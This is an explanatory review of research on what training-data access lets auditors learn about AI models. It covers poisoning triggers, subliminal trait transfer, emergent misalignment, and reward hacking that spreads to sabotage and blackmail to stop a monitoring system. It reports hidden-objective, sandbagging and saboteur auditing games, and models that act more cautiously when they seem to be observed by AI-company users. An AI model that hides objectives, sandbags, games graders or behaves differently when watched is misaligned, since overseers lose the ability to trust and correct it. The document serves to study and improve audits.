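A rule like China's, which tolerates a certain percentage of bad items, therefore measures the wrong quantity for this threat. The data are still a better guide here than in most of the experiments that follow, because the planted documents contain both the trigger and the behavior, and an auditor who found one could understand it. Souly and colleagues add that the defender can inspect the dataset and the model after the attacker has chosen the documents.

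Gibberish is a simple behavior, and the team did not test whether it would survive post-training. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that poison planted only in pre-training could survive clean post-training in models with up to 4 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found a less durable effect when planted text made models favor one of two named entities. After fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in one with 1.3 billion. An auditor who found planted documents in a pre-training corpus would therefore still have to test the finished model to learn whether the documents had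 affected its behavior.

### Harmless-looking data can carry a trait

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, as the Olmo team did. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When they asked the student about its favorite animal, it sometimes said cats.

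Cloud's team found that number lists passed on a trait mainly when the teacher and student had started from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the proposed explanation. Fine-tuning the teacher to have a trait moves its weights in some direction. If the student starts from the same weights, a small update that makes it imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject tends to move its weights in that direction too. Two companies could therefore fine-tune on the same file and get different results if only one started from the teacher's base model.

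Later experiments have found exceptions to this condition, though mostly weak ones. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned thousands of small students on number lists from teachers that favored a particular animal. They compared each student with controls that had trained on lists from a model without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median gain among those students |
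|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million lists, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in only a few percent. Skills can also pass between models this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions. Training on those answers raised the accuracy of a student with the same base model by at least 16.8 percentage points, but a student from another family did no better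 than its control.

Subliminal learning also depends on how the developer fine-tunes and prompts the student. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Their student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when they used the same system prompt in training and testing, but in 12.9% when they left the prompt out of the test. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, or when they updated all of a model's weights, and concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA. That conclusion looks too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in a small model by updating all its weights.

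Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher had used each number. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. An auditor with lists from an ordinary model for comparison could perhaps notice that some numbers were too common, but could not tell from the frequencies which animal the teacher liked, or that animals were involved at all. Knowing which model wrote the data and how its developers had trained it would be more useful.

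In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data that passed safety screening could still make a small model misaligned.

### Narrow data can have broad effects

Training data with an obvious fault can also produce a much wider fault in a model's behavior. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

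The experiment had two controls. One set of models was trained on secure answers to the same requests. Another was trained on the same insecure answers, but with requests that asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned in the original tests. An auditor who ran a security scanner over the answers would have found the same flaws in the teaching dataset as in the one that caused misalignment. Betley's team suggested that the request matters because a legitimate purpose gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

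The main effect also appears in larger models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in four model families, one of which has 397 billion parameters.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and found almost no misalignment with the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the requests in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching dataset reached only 0.3%.

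Diluting the insecure code hid the problem in a similar way. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. Less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned in the standard test, but the rate was 22.3% with a system prompt requiring answers formatted as Python strings. In another experiment, the team trained on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, and the rate with the same prompt fell to 0.41%. The order of training may therefore also matter, though the team did not set out to compare the two arrangements.

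Only a tester who had seen the insecure code would have had much reason to ask for answers in the form of Python strings.

### The same cheating can teach different lessons

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as getting a high score from a grader while bypassing the intended goal. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to reward hack on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers added an instruction that presented the hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but did not develop the wider misalignment.

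In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result with Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating over a correct solution. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so in almost every attempt. They also became more misaligned in other situations, such as one where they could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system. Models given an instruction that called the cheating acceptable cheated just as thoroughly, but in the other situations they scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

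The researchers then generated about 56,000 documents with the same message, that reward hacking is a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. The model's answers then favored reward hacking, even when the researchers argued with it. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models trained with neither the documents nor the instruction. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models. An auditor who read the documents, or questioned the model about them, would have expected the training to reduce misalignment.

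Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and misbehavior that the model had already learned in pre-training. They tested only one model and one set of tasks. They also used 200 million tokens of such text, and commercial developers may use far more.

The instruction's reliability is still unsettled. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that asking for the hack during fine-tuning reduced hacking afterwards, while instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But Jose and Stastny cite another replication of Anthropic's work that found no measurable benefit.

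The instruction can also become a trigger for misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer trivia wrongly and be honest about everything else. When they gave the trained model the same instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 21.6% when a different model had written the wrong answers used in training. An auditor would therefore need the instructions that accompanied each training example and would have to test the finished model with them.

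### Good and bad data interact

Auditors often examine datasets one at a time because different suppliers provide them, but the effect of one dataset can depend on the others. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthened the effect of bad data. If each source had a fixed effect, clean data should have weakened the bad data's effect or left it unchanged.

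In the main experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training alone did not explain the change, because a student trained on just the 5,000 lists for the same number of steps still never used German.

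They found the same pattern with other behaviors. The table gives the rate of each one when the trigger is present:

| Behavior | Planted examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| A language model answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| A language model adopts a 19th-century persona after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| A language model gives misaligned answers after training on reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% |
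| An image classifier misreads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The two datasets in the reward-hacking experiment were the same size, so the mixed one contained only a fifth as many bad examples as the other. An auditor who counted the bad examples would have rated the mixed dataset safer. Before any of this training, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. Every planted list contains both the number task and the name Michael, so either could account for the German. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the student then shows nothing unusual in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. In the model, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the name is

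*L* = 1 / (1 + *t*/*P* + *t*/(*a* + *q* × *C*))

*P* and *C* are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *t* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers set them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 planted examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

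The German disappeared when the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, and also when they removed the names from all the examples. In the reward-hacking experiment, however, one set of general instructions still raised misalignment to 9.7%.

Nobody knows how common this is outside experiments designed to produce it. The language models were small, nearly all the experiments used LoRA, and the researchers have not tested pre-training. With enough planted examples, one model learned the German without any clean data. In other work, clean data weakened the trait or, as in the poisoning experiments with 250 documents, made no difference. So an auditor could not assume that clean data would make a mixture safer or more dangerous. An auditor who fine-tuned a test model on only the suspicious dataset could wrongly clear that dataset.

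Bad data can even help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on a fixed amount of text from C4, the filtered web corpus, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on one test:

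| Correction after pre-training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means adjusting a model's internal states while it writes. The 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but every correction left it less toxic than the model trained without that text. Li and colleagues found that a model with more examples of toxicity represented it more distinctly, which probably made it easier to suppress without disturbing other things. The benefit shrank when they added more than about 10% 4chan text. The strong steering that gave the 4chan model its score of 2.6 also damaged its general ability to predict text more than it damaged the other model's.

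An auditor could have measured the exact share of toxic posts in the corpus. To predict whether those posts would make the released model more or less toxic, the auditor would also have needed to know how the developer planned to correct the model. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that early exposure to stories of misbehaving AI left a model better behaved after post-training.

### Reinforcement learning has no fixed corpus

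In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, so its developer may start with only a list of tasks. Jose and Stastny could have given an auditor a dataset of 103 programming problems, none of which contained blackmail or sabotage. The whole training run took only 24 updates.

The researchers also trained models on the same tasks after closing the loopholes in the grader. Those models did not learn to hack and were less misaligned. The difference between the two runs was in the program that checked the answers, so someone who read only the problems could not have told them apart. An auditor would have to examine the tasks and the grader together, and try to get a high score without solving the problems.

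Saved attempts would show the model cheating, but not how it would behave elsewhere. Models trained with an inoculation instruction also cheated in almost every attempt, yet they behaved much better after training.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher, can also work without a fixed corpus. In one version, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues used this method with a teacher that favored bears. They gave the student the openings of ordinary documents and discarded any text that mentioned bears or related words. The student still picked up the preference, including in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. An auditor who saved all the text would have had only the student's harmless continuations. The preference came through the teacher's probabilities, which covered about 50,000 possible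 tokens at each position.

When the researchers left animal names out of those probabilities, much less of the preference transferred. A developer who knew about the preference could therefore block most of it, but one worried about an unknown trait would not know which words to leave out.

### How far this applies to commercial models

Most of these researchers set out to produce a strange result, and many used models far smaller than commercial ones. Simple tests would also have caught several of the effects. Asking a model about its favorite animal reveals an acquired preference for cats, and Betley's team exposed the insecure-code models' behavior with a handful of open-ended questions.

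The exact rates also deserve some caution. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of emergent misalignment use a small set of questions, and the measured rate changes with the questions, the model that judges the answers and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. The standard method can also misclassify a loss of ability as bad intentions. In more detailed tests of 8 models and 13 datasets, the team found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

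The conditions behind these effects are nevertheless ordinary. Companies train on text from other models, combine data from many sources and use reinforcement learning with imperfect graders. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that the technique protects only partly against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

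A model's behavior after fine-tuning depends partly on what was already in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal states on test questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. An auditor with only the fine-tuning data could not have made that prediction. The same data can produce different behavior if the starting model, the order of training, the instructions or the reward changes.

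## Blind exercises that test what auditors can find

In most experiments on how data change behavior, the researchers knew what they had put into the data and which behavior to look for, but someone auditing a commercial model knows neither. The closest thing to a direct test of an audit is an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a hidden property and other people try to find it in a limited time. The organizers can give different auditors different access, and they can score the results because they know what the hidden property is.

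### The hidden-objective game

In the best-known exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what earns high scores from reward models, the graders in reinforcement learning. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), one of these beliefs was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, which the team then trained it to conceal.

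*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for the objective and three found it. The team that failed could only query the model through a programming interface. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts that team with one that had the model's weights and its training data and found the objective.

That comparison suggests that access mattered, but it does not show which kind, because the successful team had both the weights and the data. Separating their effects would have required one team with only the data and another with only the weights. Even then, with so few teams, a difference in skill could have decided the outcome.

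People can play an auditing game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. The agents could chat with the model, examine its internal states and search its training data by meaning. A single agent found the model's hidden objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

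Anthropic found that searching the training data and using tools to examine internal states were both key to winning the game. This is the best evidence from the game that training data help auditors in a way other tools don't. The evidence is limited because the researchers also used this game to develop the agents. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways a person would not, so human auditors might benefit from different tools.

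Some of the false beliefs can also be recovered without the data. *Diff Mining* describes a method that looks for tokens the model favors more strongly after fine-tuning than before. These included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), each from a different belief. On Spanish text, the method produced words for colors, which matched a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers that mention a color. But the researchers could compare these words with a list of the beliefs. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have had to guess what it meant, and an obvious next step would have been to search the training documents for the word.

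### Games with many models

Sheshadri's team built AuditBench, a benchmark of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. With ordinary chat access the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining internal states helped with some models, but none did as well overall.

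The agent had no access to the training data, but it could sometimes use the model to learn what the data contained. One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like the users in its training conversations. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model, while an agent with only chat access rarely found it.

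Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models trained on invented documents describing the behavior. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, models trained on example conversations and given stronger training against confessing. A success rate measured on one kind of planted behavior may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

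AuditBench cannot measure false alarms because every model in it has something to find. Two other games included benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

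The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when it averaged and summarized thousands of conversations. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The test was fairly easy in that Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, but harder than usual in that even the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released ones.

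A game run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic went much worse for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could recognize sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during tests. Two of the five models did this. The other three were benign, though the organizers could give them harmless quirks to test for false alarms. The auditors did not know how the models were trained. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and examining internal states, they classified one model correctly, missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models.

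The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, where random guessing would average two and a half. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved benign models as well, so it was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues tested only one team of auditors on ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to estimate a general success rate.

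Neither game tested whether the fine-tuning data would have helped the auditors. In the sandbagging game, the data might have shown that some of the benign models were not sandbagging. The auditors had to interpret the benign models' odd behavior without knowing where it came from.

### Auditors that read the fine-tuning data

The closest test of data access on its own addresses a different problem, which is that a few customers may remove a commercial model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on their own files. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI auditor that investigates a fine-tuning job and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful jobs, whose datasets had passed ordinary content filters, and five benign ones, auditing each job 20 separate times.

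The researchers varied what the auditor could use. The table shows the AUC and the share of audits of harmful jobs that the auditor flagged when the cutoff allowed a false-alarm rate of 1% or 5%.

| Auditor's access | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
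| Data and queries | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The data alone were far more useful than queries alone. Several of the harmful models behaved well except in response to particular prompts, which the auditor could work out from the data. In one case, the auditor found a trigger phrase in the file, put it before a harmful request and got a harmful answer. The full set of tools made such tests easier. It included a summary of the whole dataset, the ability to run code and harmful requests that the auditor could adapt to what it had read. The summary helped the auditor find a dataset in which only 1% of examples were harmful.

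Letting the auditor query the model as well as inspect the data slightly reduced detection, probably because the auditor also found small weaknesses in benign models and raised those models' scores. Some of those false alarms are debatable, because one benign dataset was the teaching version of the insecure code, which Dubiński and colleagues found is not entirely harmless.

The detection rates at 1% false alarms are fragile because only 100 audits covered benign jobs, so a single false alarm makes up the whole 1%. When the researchers removed only the auditor's ability to run code, detection fell from 56.2% to 4.2% at that cutoff but hardly changed at 5% false alarms. The 160 audits of harmful jobs also covered only eight datasets. But the gap between auditing the data and querying the model is large at both cutoffs, and it is the clearest result so far on what seeing the data adds.

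Egler's auditor knew it was looking for harm. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers could tell which of several behaviors a dataset would cause. They used software to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in an unrelated way. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

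The team asked 25 machine learning researchers to read a selection from 64 of these datasets and choose from a list of eight behaviors. Four failed a check with an obvious answer, and the results cover the other 21:

| Reader | Named a behavior the dataset caused | Named the behavior the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

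Guessing scores 50% in the first column because many datasets caused several behaviors. This also inflates GPT-5.6 Sol's score. When it missed the intended behavior, it usually answered that the model would resist being shut down, which was true of 67% of the datasets.

Readers would probably do better with ordinary data, because the search had favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset. But they could choose from a list of eight behaviors, which a real auditor does not have.

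Many of the effects that expert readers miss still carry over between models, so they depend at least partly on the data. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on each dataset in the full collection, 72% of the datasets caused the intended behavior in all five. For the datasets whose effects three AI auditors had all failed to predict, the figure was 53%. Better methods of reading data might therefore predict some of the effects that readers now miss.

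Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, developed one such method. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a fault such as deception. Leading AI models that saw 100 examples and gave a probability reached AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.65. The new method reached 0.801. An AI agent first investigates the dataset and writes a report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. Another step uses the report to score how coherently the data push toward each fault. A logistic regression then turns four numbers into a probability *p*:

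ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*α* + *w*₂*γ* + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*

Here *α* is how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, *γ* is the dataset's score for that fault, *B* is its highest score for any fault, and *b* is how often the model showed the fault before fine-tuning. The researchers estimated the weights *w* from weaker models, then tested the forecasts on five stronger models and on new datasets. In a test where half the cases had developed the fault, the forecasts were right 69.7% of the time.

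The regression relied almost entirely on *B*, so the method mostly detects that a dataset is bad in some way and is less useful for predicting which fault will follow. Chen and colleagues also measured faults with multiple-choice questions. When they used the method to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, the resulting models usually did better on those questions but showed little sign of improvement in open-ended conversations.

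### Trading access for queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho studied how much an auditor's results improve with deeper access to the model, more queries or more computing power. They simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that learned to do an audit from examples with known answers. Access ranged from the model's final answer to the internal states of all its layers, and they measured computing power by the size of the probe.

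One task was to estimate a classifier's fairness gap:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

In another task, the probe had to detect when a developer had reported the model's answer to a question other than the one the auditor asked. The last task was to recognize lies by four large language models. The table shows how each resource changed the results, with errors for the fairness task and AUCs for the others.

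| Task | More queries | More computing power | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10, given a large enough probe | Error fell by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulated answers | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped beyond the smallest probes | AUC rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Lies | AUC rose by about 0.17 without internal states and 0.06 with them | AUC rose by at most 0.035 | AUC rose by 0.13 with the layer nearest the output, then very little |

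The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so more outputs improve the estimate and internal states add little. But without deeper access, the probe for manipulated answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, because a bare yes or no could be the honest answer to either question.

When detecting lies, more queries could partly make up for less access to the model. A probe that used 3,000 conversations but no internal states reached an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached by a probe that used 100 conversations and internal states from one layer. Such comparisons could help an auditor negotiate with a company that refuses access to the model's internals, but they may not apply to a new problem. Even with the most queries and full access, the lie detectors' average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained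 on, and more queries often made this worse.

In the paper's title, "data" means the queries an auditor can make. The simulated auditors never see the audited model's training data, and Goyal and colleagues mention such access only as something a later study could add. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against opening training data.

### How to measure what the data add

Auditors can find some planted behaviors, and the training data helped them in the hidden-objective game and the fine-tuning audits. But in nearly all these exercises, researchers had planted the fault, usually by fine-tuning directly on the behavior or on descriptions of it. A fault planted this way may leave clearer traces than one that develops by accident. The exercises often used few different models or datasets, and only Egler's study reported results when nothing changed except the fine-tuning data.

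A better experiment would give every auditor the same access to the same models and choose at random which auditors also get the training data. Half the models would have no serious fault, and the auditors would not know the proportion. Some of the faulty models should come from ordinary training that went wrong. The organizers would compare detection rates and false alarms with and without the training data, first for auditors who can only query the model and then for auditors who also have its weights. Another group would get only the data.

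For a fair comparison, the auditors without the training data would also need a file to read, equally long and on similar subjects but clearly labeled as coming from elsewhere. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave automated auditors records of how a model had behaved on an earlier test. The reward hacking they provoked rose in all four combinations of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale, but a summary of the earlier test, without any records, produced most of the increase. Giving the auditors an outside codebase to make their scenarios more realistic lowered the score in one combination from 4.8 to 1.3. An auditor with a training dataset might likewise do better or worse just because the extra text gave it ideas about what to try.

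The choice of training data could decide the result in advance. AuditBench released its training data, so researchers could add data access to that benchmark fairly easily. However, the training files demonstrate or describe the hidden behavior, so an auditor who read them would often know the answer at once. Ye's datasets have the opposite bias, because the search selected them to surprise readers. The experiment should include both kinds of data and report the results separately. It should also hide some of the fine-tuning files in a much larger corpus, because an auditor of a commercial model would have to find the relevant documents first.

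Suppose auditors without the data succeed 35% of the time, about the AuditBench rate with chat access, and the organizers want to be able to detect an improvement to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of faulty models in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [0.35 × 0.65 + 0.50 × 0.50]/(0.50 − 0.35)² ≈ 166

That is about three times as many models as AuditBench has. The organizers could reduce the number somewhat by using the same models in every group and having a fresh AI auditor examine each one. Human auditors could repeat a smaller part of the experiment, each seeing a given model only once.

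## What an auditor would need to see for each claim

Nobody has yet run such a trial, so auditors have to rely on less direct evidence when deciding what to ask for. What they need depends on the claim. Checking whether a developer used one book requires far less material than ruling out a hidden trigger. Some of the most useful material for judging behavior is outside the corpus.

### Levels of disclosure

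Shen and colleagues divide disclosures into five levels, according to what the developer hands over:

1. descriptions of the data, such as their size, sources and cleaning
2. descriptions of the supply chain, such as who collected, sold or labeled the data, and under what license
3. yes-or-no answers to membership queries, which ask whether a given document is in the data
4. part of the data, such as a random sample or the prompts that generated synthetic text
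5. the full dataset for one or more stages of training

To learn whether a model trained on their book, an author would need the developer to at least answer a membership query. California and the EU require only descriptions of training data in public summaries, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires developers to answer such queries.

Even a yes-or-no answer depends on what counts as a match, since exact searches miss paraphrases and translations. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model reproduced a passage by combining fragments, although none of the passage's distinctive runs of words appeared in its training data. An honest "no" therefore does not guarantee that the model cannot output the text, and only someone with access to the data can check that the answer is honest.

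An auditor needs the whole dataset or a large random sample of it to judge whether it represents a population. But Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer with too few examples from a minority group can give those examples more weight during training, and the model may then treat the group fairly. A developer who starts with balanced data may still introduce a bias later. No current disclosure rule covers weighting inside the training algorithm.

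The same is true of most other behavior. Models that had trained on some 4chan posts were less toxic after correction than models that had not, so clean data are not necessary for good behavior. Data that look clean are not sufficient either, since training on lists of numbers passed a preference for cats from one model to another. Specialized knowledge is a partial exception, because filtering the training data can remove it.

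### Matching access to the claim

The table sets out six claims that a developer or a critic might make, with the least access that would allow a serious check.

| Claim | Minimum access | Best available method | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer used a named work | Membership queries, with a way to check the answers against the data | Text search that tolerates small changes | Whether this particular model trained on the copy; use of a paraphrase or translation |
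| The corpus contains nothing of a certain kind | The full corpus, the filtering code and a sample of discarded documents | Term lists and classifiers, tested first on known examples | Material in a form that the search does not recognize |
| This model came from this corpus alone | The data in training order, code, settings and checkpoints | A commitment to the data before training, then exact replay of random segments | Small additions in segments that nobody replayed; most reinforcement learning |
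| The model lacks a piece of knowledge | The finished model, with permission to fine-tune it | Expert questions with and without a search tool, then fine-tuning to see how fast it learns | What an attacker with better data could teach it |
| The model has no hidden trigger | Data from every stage, the weights and a large number of queries | A search of the data for suspicious patterns, which the auditor then tries on the model | Triggers that leave no recognizable trace in the data |
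| The model behaves well in deployment | The whole product, including its system prompt, tools and filters; post-training data and graders; records of real use | Tests designed with the training materials in hand, then monitoring after release | Situations that nobody tried; behavior that changes when the model detects a test |

An auditor can check what a corpus contains without running the model. Checking claims about the model's knowledge, triggers or conduct requires the model itself, and the data mainly help the auditor decide what to test.

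A clean search of a full corpus is much stronger evidence than a clean sample. If *k* forbidden documents are in the corpus and a search with recall *r* misses each one independently, the chance that it catches none is

(1 − *r*)*ᵏ*

At the influenza search's recall of 0.57, the chance of missing all *k* documents is about 3% when *k* is 4, so finding nothing would make it unlikely that four or more were present. This calculation assumes that misses are independent, which they rarely are. If every forbidden document is in Korean, a search with English terms is as likely to miss four thousand of them as four. The auditor therefore has to measure recall separately for each language and type of document.

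The developer's filtering code can reveal gaps like this one, and Shen and colleagues suggest that regulators inspect such code to confirm that the developer processed the data as described. A sample of discarded documents is also useful, since Dodge's team had to rebuild C4 without its word filter to learn what the filter had done. The auditor should also ask for the reasons behind the filter. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that access alone does not expose the judgments that developers present as technical steps. For example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusal of a request in a test of dangerous abilities as a success, because it preferred overestimating the model's abilities to missing one. Someone at a company also has to decide which virology papers count as dangerous, and the code records the decision but not the reasons for it.

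To check a claim about behavior, an auditor needs to know how often and when the model trained on each source. For example, documents about misbehaving AI improved a finished model or made it worse depending on when researchers added them. The auditor also needs the data order to replay the training.

Post-training data are far smaller than the pre-training corpus and often more informative. The auditor should see the fine-tuning examples with their instructions, because fine-tuning on the same insecure code affected models differently depending on how the user had asked for it. Preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers, should come with the guidance given to the people or models that chose between them. For reinforcement learning, the auditor needs the tasks, the grader and the model's saved attempts to check whether the model found loopholes in the grader.

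An auditor who cannot replay any training can still use checkpoints, and needs only the ability to query them. The auditor can ask the model the same questions before and after each training stage to find out when a behavior appeared and which data to read first.

The right to run the model should include running it under realistic conditions. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but an auditor working through a company account could still get an unduly favorable impression.

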